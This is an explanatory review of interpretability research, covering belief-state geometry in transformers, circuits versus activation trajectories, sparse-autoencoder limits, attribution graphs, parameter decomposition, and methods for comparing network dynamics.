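Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sources like this one. For a source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64 entries of the final residual stream recovered the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle.

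Another source emitted two random bits followed by a third bit that depended on them. This source has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer still represented those states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained these beliefs, and the researchers could read them only from all the layers joined together.

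The study did not test how the transformer updates its beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in one-layer transformers adds up a separate contribution from every earlier token, and that the contributions shrink with distance. An observer using Bayes' rule would instead calculate each belief from the previous one.

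In the two-state source, a single A moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.8, a change of 0.3, and each further step multiplies that change by 0.8. For A followed by B, adding the changes to the starting belief gives 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.3 = 0.44, close to the exact 0.42. For A followed by A, it gives 1.04, which is impossible for a probability; the exact value is 0.92. The sum therefore needs a nonlinear correction. In the trained transformers, the MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, made that correction.

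This complicates the idea of a trajectory. The beliefs follow Bayes' rule from token to token, but the network doesn't compute each belief from the previous one. Its attention reads from earlier tokens before the MLP has finished computing the beliefs there, so changing a finished belief at one token wouldn't change the belief at the next.

### Beliefs in more natural settings

Natural text has no known hidden variable to track, so researchers have to add one. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used Gemma 2 2B to generate 400,000 passages while steering it along one of eight SAE directions at a time. The active direction usually stayed the same from token to token and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text learned to track the hidden variable. A linear readout explained 49% of the variance in the ideal beliefs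 and identified the active direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an observer who knew the whole process. A model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random did nearly as well, at 41% and 52%, so only the differences of 8 and 6 percentage points can come from learning the ring structure.

Jerpelea also averaged the transformer's activations for each of the eight directions. The averages seemed to form a ring, but this could have come from tokens just after a switch, which could still carry traces of the neighbouring direction. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only tokens from before the first switch. A ring then explained 38% of the variation between the averages, and the true order of the directions fitted best out of all 2,520 possible orders. In the two comparison models, the true order did not stand out. In this case, how a variable moves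 shaped how the model represents its values.

Existing language models also update their estimates over the course of a text. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B a thousand random numbers with an average of 300, then switched the average to 700. The model's predictions quickly moved to the new average, but they also spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The activations moved between two regions along a curve. Steering the activations halfway along a straight line between the regions made the predictions much too spread out, while steering along the curve largely preserved their shape.

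The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identified 13 groups of features in Gemma 2 9B that might represent beliefs, but only a few passed its statistical tests. The paper describes the findings as preliminary.

Reading a belief from activations is also a weak test. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to predict rewards in tasks that mice had performed. Linear readouts explained 61–67% of the variance in the ideal beliefs, but they explained 38–41% even in untrained networks. Only the trained networks matched how these beliefs change over time, which is a reason to test how activations change as well as what they encode.

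### What is a transformer's full state?

All these methods follow one activation per token, so, like the studies of layers, they leave out what attention brings in from other tokens. At every layer, the model stores a *key* and a *value* for each token. The value is the information that attention can carry to later tokens, and the key helps determine how much of it each one receives.

A complete state would include the newest token and the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer. With the weights, these are enough to calculate the next token's probabilities and the new keys and values to store. In Llama 3.1 8B, the keys and values take up 65,536 numbers per token, sixteen times as many as one layer's residual stream. The text alone would also be a complete state, because running the model on it recreates everything else, but it doesn't explain what the model does with the words.

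The complete state gets longer with every token, and its old entries never change. It can't return to an earlier value, so it has no fixed points or closed orbits. Only a summary of the state, such as a belief, can have these. A summary has dynamics of its own if its present value and the next token determine its next value. Researchers could test this by finding different texts with the same summary, adding the same words to each, and checking whether the summaries still match.

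This matters most for long chains of reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. At step 40, attention can still retrieve a number from step 3 even if the number has disappeared from the current activation. A researcher could test whether the model is carrying the number along or looking it up by altering the stored values at step 3 and seeing whether the later steps change.

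The written words can also carry a result from the model's last layer to the next token's first layer, which the stored values can't. Attention passes a result only to higher layers of later tokens, so a calculation with more successive steps than the model has layers must pass through the text. An account of such reasoning that follows only the activations would miss part of the path.

### Features with a history

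These methods mostly keep features and add information about how they change across the text. Temporal Feature Analysis still contains an ordinary SAE, and Lubana and colleagues write that it "augments the toolbox rather than replacing it". Luo and colleagues add one number to each feature.

Belief states may offer a closer link between the two views. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent hidden sources. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately takes 10. The transformers used about 10, with a separate subspace for each source, although they had room for more. Each subspace resembles a feature of a few dimensions, and the position within it is a belief that changes by a known rule.

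Single features also seem to be too small a unit for context. In Temporal Feature Analysis, about 2,000 dictionary entries take part in the predictable code, but they vary together in only 20 to 30 effective dimensions. Lubana and colleagues conclude that features are better understood as low-dimensional surfaces on which activity moves over time. To replace a list of features, though, such an account would need the rule for how the activity moves, and so far researchers know that rule mainly for sources they built themselves.

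## The case for circuits and weights

A language model's weights contain the whole rule that produces the next activation, so nobody has to infer it. But there are millions or billions of weights, and most probably do little on any given text. On the circuit view, an explanation is incomplete until it identifies the connections that produce each activation from earlier ones. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, require a circuit to be minimal, with no components or connections that its task doesn't need.

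Barez and colleagues trace research on both circuits and trajectories to early work on recurrent networks. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow a network's state as it processed a sentence word by word. Soon afterwards, other researchers rewrote such networks as finite automata, which are lists of states and the transitions between them. The modern circuits programme dates from 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues described networks as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms.

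### Why a circuit is not a trajectory

Circuits and dynamics both concern how one state leads to the next, but they are different units of analysis because different wiring can produce the same motion. In the two-neuron example, A excites B and B inhibits A, and their rates circle around (20, 20). Suppose instead that B has no direct connection to A, but excites a third cell, C, whose rate rises and falls with B's, and C inhibits A. Recordings of A and B would be the same in both cases, and so would any rule of motion fitted to them. If an experimenter then holds C at its resting rate, the pair goes from (30, 20) to (20, 30) to (20, 20) and stops. With the original wiring, which has no C, the pair keeps circling.

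A circuit's wiring explains the motion that a trajectory describes. On Barack and Krakauer's Hopfieldian view, the wiring is secondary because both arrangements produce the same dynamics. A Sherringtonian can answer that the two arrangements behave differently once C is damaged. I think neither side has persuaded the other because the Hopfieldian is right about the intact animal and the Sherringtonian is right about the injured one.

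Because of the same disagreement, circuits and manifolds are competing explanations in research on decisions and memory. But experimenters know too little about motor cortex's wiring to rely much on circuits there. Treating wiring as secondary is less natural for language models, where researchers can read every weight.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and PCA usually analyse one layer's activations in isolation. Supporters of the circuit view object that these methods may find features of the *activations*, which help describe how the activations are distributed, but miss features of the *model*, which are the variables its computations use. They base this objection on four problems.

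One reason to study circuits and weights is that activations can contain patterns the model ignores. Suppose a model adds two numbers, x and y, and y equals x² throughout its data. Its activations then lie on a parabola, and an SAE might find many features along it. But the model doesn't use the relation between x and y, and would add any other pair just as well.

An SAE may also divide up a curve differently from the model. It might use 500 features, each covering a short stretch of the curve, while later layers use only 100 directions. Those directions might be widely spaced along most of the curve and very closely spaced along the few stretches that affect the output. The activations alone don't show which stretches affect the output.

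The third problem is that an SAE can learn a combination of features as a single feature. Suppose a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, with one entry each for red, blue, square and circle. A red square is then (1, 0, 1, 0). An SAE could rebuild it from two features, "red" and "square", each at strength 1. It could also use a single "red square" feature at strength 1.41, the length of the vector, because each direction in its dictionary has length 1. The sparsity penalty is 2λ for the separate features and 1.41λ for the combined one, so training favours the combined one.

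Whether that is the right choice depends on the next layer. In this table, unit P reads the red entry. Unit Q adds the red and square entries, subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero.

| Object | Activation | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

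A model uses colour as a separate variable if its next layer has only units like P, and uses combinations if that layer has only units like Q. The two models' activations at the current layer are identical, so analysing those activations cannot distinguish the models.

SAEs don't always learn a feature for each combination. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, an SAE would need 10,000 features to cover every combination but only 200 to cover colours and shapes separately, so one with a limited dictionary might well learn the separate features. But it would have learned them because there are fewer of them, which wouldn't show that the model uses them.

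The last problem is that computations leave by-products in the activations. A layer might approximate x² with ten ReLU units, which the next layer combines into one weighted sum. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space affects the result, but the activations vary along several, and neither PCA nor an SAE is designed to pick out the one that matters. If thousands of such computations share the same units, the by-products could look meaningful, because each set appears only when its computation is running.

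A model might not have a single set of features per layer. For example, a model could represent a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits might read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the "size" direction, which also represents the size of houses. Either set of directions describes the activation completely, so a dictionary that added up both would count everything twice. But a dictionary of only animals would make a circuit that reads size appear to have a thousand connections, and a dictionary of only attributes would make one that reads "elephant" appear to have fifty.

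### Can intervention rescue the features?

Features can be tested by steering along them or removing them, but a successful steering test shows only that a direction overlaps with something the model uses, not that it is the variable the model uses. These tests work well for by-products, because pushing along a direction that the next layer doesn't read changes nothing. They work less well for combinations. Moving an activation one unit along the "red square" direction raises its red entry by 0.71, so unit P responds, although P doesn't use information about squares.

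Researchers can also take downstream effects into account when they choose the features. In the x² example, they could calculate the gradient, which is how much the output changes when each of the ten units changes slightly. The gradient always points along the one direction that matters, so PCA on gradients would find it at once. Other methods train an SAE to preserve the model's final output, or learn what a layer does to its input. Using any of these methods means accepting the main point, since they no longer treat activations in isolation. They also don't solve every problem. If a layer only rotates a parabola, a method that learns to predict the layer's output could still describe the layer with features that cover the parabola.

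Some defenders of SAEs accept that the features may be in the wrong combinations but say this matters little. They argue that someone who finds "red square" and "red circle" has learned that the model distinguishes colours and shapes, and can group the two to recover "red". This defence is fair if the aim is to find out what a model knows. But a network's raw units also contain every feature in some combination, and hardly anyone can read them.

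Researchers can't tell from the weights alone what a variable is about. A person could understand exactly how a classifier separates class A from class B and still not know whether the classifier is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. The same weights might be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another. Researchers therefore have to look at the inputs that activate a circuit, even if they found the circuit in the weights.

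### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's method keeps features as the nodes of a circuit but learns them from what layers do. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use *transcoders*. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of an MLP from its input, using a small number of active features from a large set. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

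a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a₁ + D_(2→l) a₂ + … + D_(l→l) a_l

Here x_l is the stream at layer l, a_l lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_l is the predicted MLP output. The matrices E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The researchers then build an *attribution graph* for a single prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends.
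2. Build a copy in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. Hold its attention patterns, and the scaling factors that normalise activations, at their recorded values.
3. Add the transcoder's remaining errors back in as fixed "error nodes", so that the copy's output matches the original's exactly.
4. Calculate an edge between each pair of active features, as the source's strength multiplied by the total weight of the direct paths to the target.
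5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Freezing the attention patterns makes step 4 simple, because each feature's input is then the sum of its incoming edges. If two features with strengths 3 and 2 connect to a third with weights 0.5 and −0.25, the edges are 1.5 and −0.5, and the third feature's input is 1.

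The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, shows several parallel paths for solving 36 + 59. Some estimate the rough size of the answer, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the final digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same logic would predict 92. The paths are probably real, but the graph doesn't predict the exact effects of disturbing them.

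The graph also contains features for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, and a short argument explains why the model needs them. Before the threshold, a feature that receives two numbers directly adds one contribution from each, so its input is f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y). It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the feature is active for both sums on the left, it must also be active for at least one on the right, where the sums are 4 and 6. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. Circuit analysis is good at this kind of explanation, which derives an intermediate variable from what the connections can and can't compute.

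Attribution graphs omit parts of the computation, most seriously why the model attends to one token rather than another. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not that the model attended to that "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it. Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing a path back stops when it reaches one. In a disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to its source. By default the graphs also omit inactive features, even when the model responded as it did because those features were suppressed.

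The copy may not work in the same way as the original either. A feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it from the original model. When the researchers disturbed the copy and the original in the same way, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine of about 0.8) but diverged more over further layers. Cross-layer features also hide some of the change from layer to layer. On a prompt about capitals and countries, transcoders trained for single layers showed a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the graph leaves out those steps.

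### Taking the weights apart

*Parameter decomposition* tries to split a model's weights into parts that add up to the original, only a few of which the model needs on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed the first such method. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains that this method was impractical because it took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. It introduced a replacement that worked on somewhat larger and more complex models, though most of these were still toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

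Their procedure has four parts:

1. Write each weight matrix as W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ. Each piece reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. Training keeps the remainder Δ small.
2. Train a second network to predict how much each piece matters at each token. This *causal importance*, g, runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
3. Multiply every piece by a number between its g and 1, and run the model with the altered weights. Choose some of these numbers at random, and others by searching for the combination that damages the output most.
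4. Adjust the pieces and the predictions of g so that the output stays close to the original, while as few pieces as possible are important at each token and each is important at few tokens.

Step 3 allows any combination of removals because a test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would be too easy to pass. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant, even though removing either one alone would change the output by 5.

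The same requirement discourages splitting. If training divided one piece into ten near-copies and marked only one as important at each token, the other nine could be switched back on and make the output far too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method between half and four times the usual number of pieces, it always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly every feature they had.

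In the main decomposition, an average token needed 205 of about 10,000 active pieces. Some of these pieces help to explain attention, which attribution graphs take as given. One piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, so a single head would have been the wrong unit for analyzing this computation. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces made little difference.

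Knowing which weights produce a behaviour should also make it possible to change the behaviour by editing them. The researchers found a piece of the weights that was important for completing emoticons, and changing the direction it writes to made the model favour faces ending in "o". But conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a case that looked easy.

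The decomposition is far from complete. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Some of the supposedly unimportant pieces also matter a lot when certain combinations of them are removed. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect resistance to such removals is desirable, because a thorough search can exploit faint noise in circuits that are doing nothing useful, but they aren't sure how much resistance is enough.

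They also point out that their circuit diagrams are still attribution graphs. These show how strongly one piece influences another but leave out how the pieces interact in the nonlinear units, so nobody could calculate the model's output from them. The researchers still had to look at the texts where a piece is important to work out what it does.

### How a model finds the end of a line

The fullest example so far is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku performs a modest task, predicting line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width. Much of the text that language models learn from has this format. To predict a break, a model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit, none of which is stated in its input. The study used prose wrapped at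 widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

The content is a character count. The researchers first used an attribution graph to find features for the position in the line. Ten of these features each respond to a range of counts, and the ranges are wider for higher counts. The researchers then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features lie along this curve, so the features and the curve describe the same thing. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped tuning in SAE features from open models, but adds that automatically generated labels often miss the features' role in counting.

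To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that contain it at one early layer. Predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only those six dimensions.

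As a line fills up, the activation moves along the curve from token to token. The heads in the model's first layer estimate the line's length from where they attend, rather than by adding the length of each new token to a running total. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent ones. For example, a head might stay on the break for 8 tokens and be able to look back over another 8. At about 4 characters per token, it contributes an estimate of 32 characters while it attends to the break and 64 once the break is out of range, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Several heads with different ranges add up to a finer estimate, and heads in the second layer sharpen it. So although the activation does move along the curve, a rule that derived each position from the previous one would misdescribe how the model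 computes it.

The wiring also explains why the count is curved. To detect the end of a line, an attention head compares the current count with the line width by taking the dot product of two vectors. If both numbers lay along straight lines, the result would be the product of the two numbers, which has no peak when the line is nearly full. The numbers could instead be angles on a circle, at 2 degrees per character. If the head's weights then turn the count forward by 10 degrees, or 5 characters, the dot product is largest when exactly 5 characters remain, whatever the width.

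| Count | Width | Characters left | Product on a line | Dot product on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 75 | 80 | 5 | 6,000 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 80 | 30 | 4,000 | 0.64 |

The heads that Gurnee and colleagues found do much the same with the real curve, which has more dimensions than a circle and so allows a sharper comparison. Their weights twist the curve for the count so that each value lines up with a slightly larger line width. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several with different offsets. Their summed output forms another curve, which represents the number of characters remaining. Removing this curve's two main dimensions again mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and shifting the activation along the curve changed whether the model broke the line.

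Near the end of the model, the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, that boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

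This case partly answers the complaint about activations, that SAE-like features can miss the variables a model uses. Dictionaries of different sizes produced features for much the same ten ranges of counts, although some features split into versions that responded to the same counts only in wide lines or only near the end of a line. The attention weights confirmed that the model uses the curve these ranges cover. The researchers had first tried to work without features and failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

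It also gives the circuit view a prediction that the curve alone would not have suggested. The researchers noticed that in records of changes to computer code, counting heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to the characters "@@" instead. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break, to which it had given a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from code, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

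## Can the same representation serve different computations?

The same representation can serve different computations, even in a very small network. A researcher could therefore list everything a system encodes and still not know what the system does with it. The choice of unit depends more on whether this can happen than on any other question. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the curve that represents the character count suits the attention heads that read it so well that the wiring helps to explain the curve's shape. If representations and computations always matched this closely, it would hardly matter which of them an explanation started from.

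### One direction, several computations

A recurrent network is *rank-one* if two lists of numbers, m and n, determine all its connections, so that the connection from neuron j to neuron i has strength mᵢnⱼ. If the network is also linear, its activity x follows

T dx/dt = −x + m(n·x) + input

The term −x makes each neuron's activity fade with time constant T, as it would in a neuron with no connections. The next term reads the activity with n and writes the result back along the direction m. If inputs also arrive along m, the state stays on that line. Between inputs, its position k on the line follows

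T dk/dt = −(1 − s)k, where s = n·m

With s = 0.5, a signal fades half as fast as in a lone neuron. With s = 1, it stays constant, and with s above 1, it grows.

Suppose the network has to choose between right and left, and positive positions favour right. T is 100 milliseconds. A pulse of 1 for right arrives, followed 100 milliseconds later by a pulse of 0.8 for left.

| s | Position just before the second pulse | Position just after it | Choice |
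|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lone neurons) | 0.37 | −0.43 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | −0.19 | Left |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Right |
| 1.5 | 1.65 | 0.85 | Right |

All four networks receive the same evidence and encode it along the same direction, and the same decoder can read the current preference from any of them. They still reach different decisions. Recent evidence counts more when s = 0.5, all evidence counts equally when s = 1, and early evidence counts most when s = 1.5.

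A defender of representations could fairly reply that the content differs, since the position represents recent evidence in one network and total evidence in another. But identifying that difference requires knowing the dynamics, meaning how the position changes over time, as well as the coding direction.

The dynamics don't determine the wiring either. Suppose two neurons, A and B, have m = (1, 1). Both n = (0.5, 0.5) and n = (1, 0) give s = 1, so both networks hold a signal along m indefinitely. In the first, each neuron excites itself and the other equally, while in the second all the excitation comes from A. If an experimenter raises only B's activity by 1, the first network settles at (0.5, 0.5) and the second returns to (0, 0). Like the selection vector in Mante and colleagues' network, n determines how much of an input lasts.

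### What the largest signals leave out

In a trained network nobody knows m and n in advance, and researchers usually begin by looking for the largest patterns in the activity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be badly misleading. In one example, a small feedforward network learned to report two features of a list of binary numbers, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network classified new examples perfectly on both, and its output layer read both by linear classification. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

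The first few principal components of that layer show clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has the same problem. It measures how similar a system's activity is for each pair of inputs, then compares the resulting table with another system's. By this measure, a network that computed both features closely resembled one that computed only the easy feature, and looked very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Even networks trained on the same hard feature didn't look particularly similar to one another.

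Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to take up more of the activity. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest is that a nonlinear feature can often be computed in several incompatible ways. A simple case is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it with either of these pairs of hidden units:

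| Inputs a, b | "a only", "b only" | "a or b", "a and b" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Adding the "only" units gives XOR, and so does subtracting "a and b" from "a or b". The "only" units have the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other pair has the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each code loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no formula converts either one into the other.

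When neuroscientists compare models with brains, they often treat the match between two people's brain activity as the best score any model could achieve. If the two people compute a feature in incompatible ways, a model could reach that score without computing the feature at all.

Large signals still matter, though they can be mistaken for the whole computation. The easy feature affected the network's output, and Lampinen and colleagues accept that its larger share of the variance has real consequences, such as how much one has to alter the activity to change the behaviour.

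Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version adds a secret key to each number and keeps the last two digits. With keys 37 and 58, the numbers 20 and 30 become 57 and 88. Their sum is 145, which leaves 45. Subtracting both keys gives −50, and adding 100 gives the correct answer, 50. With fresh random keys each time, the encrypted numbers on their own would look like noise. Real schemes can carry out any combination of additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers, but they are too slow for many practical uses. The researchers suggest that inefficiency like this may lead brains and trained networks to use more readable formats.

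### When noise ties representation to function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a network has in the simplest case, a two-layer linear network:

hidden activity = W₁x

output = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, although the hidden activity can change drastically. For a task about a hierarchy of items, Braun and colleagues found a solution in which the hidden activity for the items formed the outline of an elephant. Conversely, if W₁ stays fixed and W₂ changes, the same hidden activity produces a different output, so one representation serves two functions.

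Real networks rarely draw elephants, and the paper looks for a reason. Good performance on new data doesn't provide one, since networks with arbitrary hidden activity can generalise just as well. Noise in the inputs doesn't either, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁. Noise in the weights is different. On average it adds an error that grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains all the training inputs.

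A network with one hidden unit shows why. If it should output 1 for an input of 1, its two weights must multiply to 1. If both weights are 1, small independent noise of variance σ² in each produces a squared error of about 2σ². If they are 10 and 0.1, the error is about 100σ², because the large weight multiplies the noise in the small one. In a larger network, minimising this error fixes how similar the hidden activity is for every pair of inputs, and these similarities follow the structure of the task. The hidden activity can then change only by rotating or reflecting the whole pattern.

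The proofs cover only linear networks. Braun and colleagues also took a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits, and arranged its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class on the training set. They also rewrote trained networks in ways that preserved their outputs exactly, for example by rescaling units or adding units whose output was not used. These versions were generally more sensitive to noise in the weights, although duplicating units averaged out some of the noise.

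The function a system computes doesn't determine its representations, but a need for robustness can. Brains and language models may both be under some pressure to be robust, because synapses fluctuate and common training methods favour small weights. Until someone measures how strong that pressure is in a given system, similar representations are weak evidence of similar computations.

### One task, different circuits

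We can learn nothing about dynamics from the linear case. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, studied recurrent networks on the task that Mante and colleagues gave their monkeys, in which a cue determines whether motion or colour matters. They varied the *activation function*, which converts a unit's total input into its activity. Many modellers had treated the choice of function as a detail. The networks used ReLU, a sigmoid (which rises smoothly from 0 to 1) or tanh (which rises smoothly from −1 to 1).

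Across 50 networks of each type, all trained to a similar standard, the tanh networks' trajectories separated as soon as the cue appeared, whereas those of the ReLU and sigmoid networks stayed close together until the stimulus arrived. The tanh networks' stable fixed points spread over sheets that retained much of the irrelevant information, while those of the other networks gathered near the two choices. Some of the difference comes from the activation function itself, since trajectories already differed between types in untrained networks. The fixed points are better evidence of a learned difference, because they differed little between types in untrained networks.

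Tolmachev and Engel then fitted a small circuit to each of the best networks. In the ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue inhibits the units that receive the irrelevant stimulus. In the tanh networks, the cue drives those units so close to their maximum that further input barely changes their activity.

The two mechanisms do the same thing until the irrelevant stimulus becomes strong. Suppose the cue contributes −2 to an irrelevant ReLU unit. A stimulus of 1 leaves the unit's activity at 0, but a stimulus of 5 raises it to 3. If the cue contributes +2 to an irrelevant tanh unit, its activity starts at 0.96 and no stimulus can raise it above 1. In the simulations, irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training biased the choices of the ReLU and sigmoid networks but had no effect on those of the tanh networks. Strong irrelevant stimuli also interfere with people's choices, which is one reason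 to doubt that the brain uses the tanh solution.

Here the differences in representation did point to differences in mechanism, but only the fitted circuits showed what those differences were and when they would affect behaviour.

### Comparing rules of motion

If activity can look alike under different rules, or different under the same rule, an obvious remedy is to compare the rules. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which aims to test whether two systems are *conjugate*. Two systems are conjugate if each state of the first can be matched with a state of the second so that taking a step in the first system and then translating the result into the second gives the same state as translating first and then taking a step in the second.

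DSA approximates this in three steps:

1. Describe each moment by the present activity together with its recent past. With enough of the past included, a linear rule can approximate even nonlinear dynamics.
2. Reduce this description to a manageable number of coordinates, and fit the matrix A that best predicts each moment from the one before.
3. For two systems with matrices A₁ and A₂, find the rotation or reflection C that makes them most alike. The distance is the smallest possible value of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖.

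In the rank-one network, the rule along m is a single number that multiplies the position. Over 100 milliseconds, that number is 0.61 if s is 0.5 and 1 if s is 1. These differ by 0.39, whatever direction m points in.

Ostrow and colleagues tested both ways in which geometry can mislead. They trained 240 recurrent networks of various designs on the three-signal memory task that Sussillo and Barak had used. Comparing the shapes of the networks' activity grouped them by design, but DSA found almost no difference between them, which fits earlier work showing that they all solve the task with the same layout of fixed points. Ostrow and colleagues also took three kinds of decision network, corresponding roughly to s below, at and above 1, and chose inputs that made the average trajectories indistinguishable. Shape comparison failed to separate the three kinds, but DSA separated them almost perfectly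 because random noise kept pushing the activity off the average path and the networks recovered differently.

In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) choose the number of coordinates automatically and speed up the search for C, so that researchers can compare large collections of networks. *InputDSA* accounts for inputs, which the original method ignores, so that two similar systems don't look different just because they receive different inputs.

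In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) make a more basic criticism, that DSA's last step allows only rotations and reflections. The two wirings of neurons A and B show the problem. A change of variables turns one network's rule into the other's, so the two are conjugate. But the squared entries add up to 1 in one rule's matrix and 2 in the other's. No rotation or reflection can change that sum, so DSA applied directly to these matrices would report a difference.

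Godara and colleagues found the same thing in simulations. They described a simple system, whose state converges to a point, in increasingly warped coordinates. DSA's distance, scaled for the number of coordinates, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8, although the system never changed.

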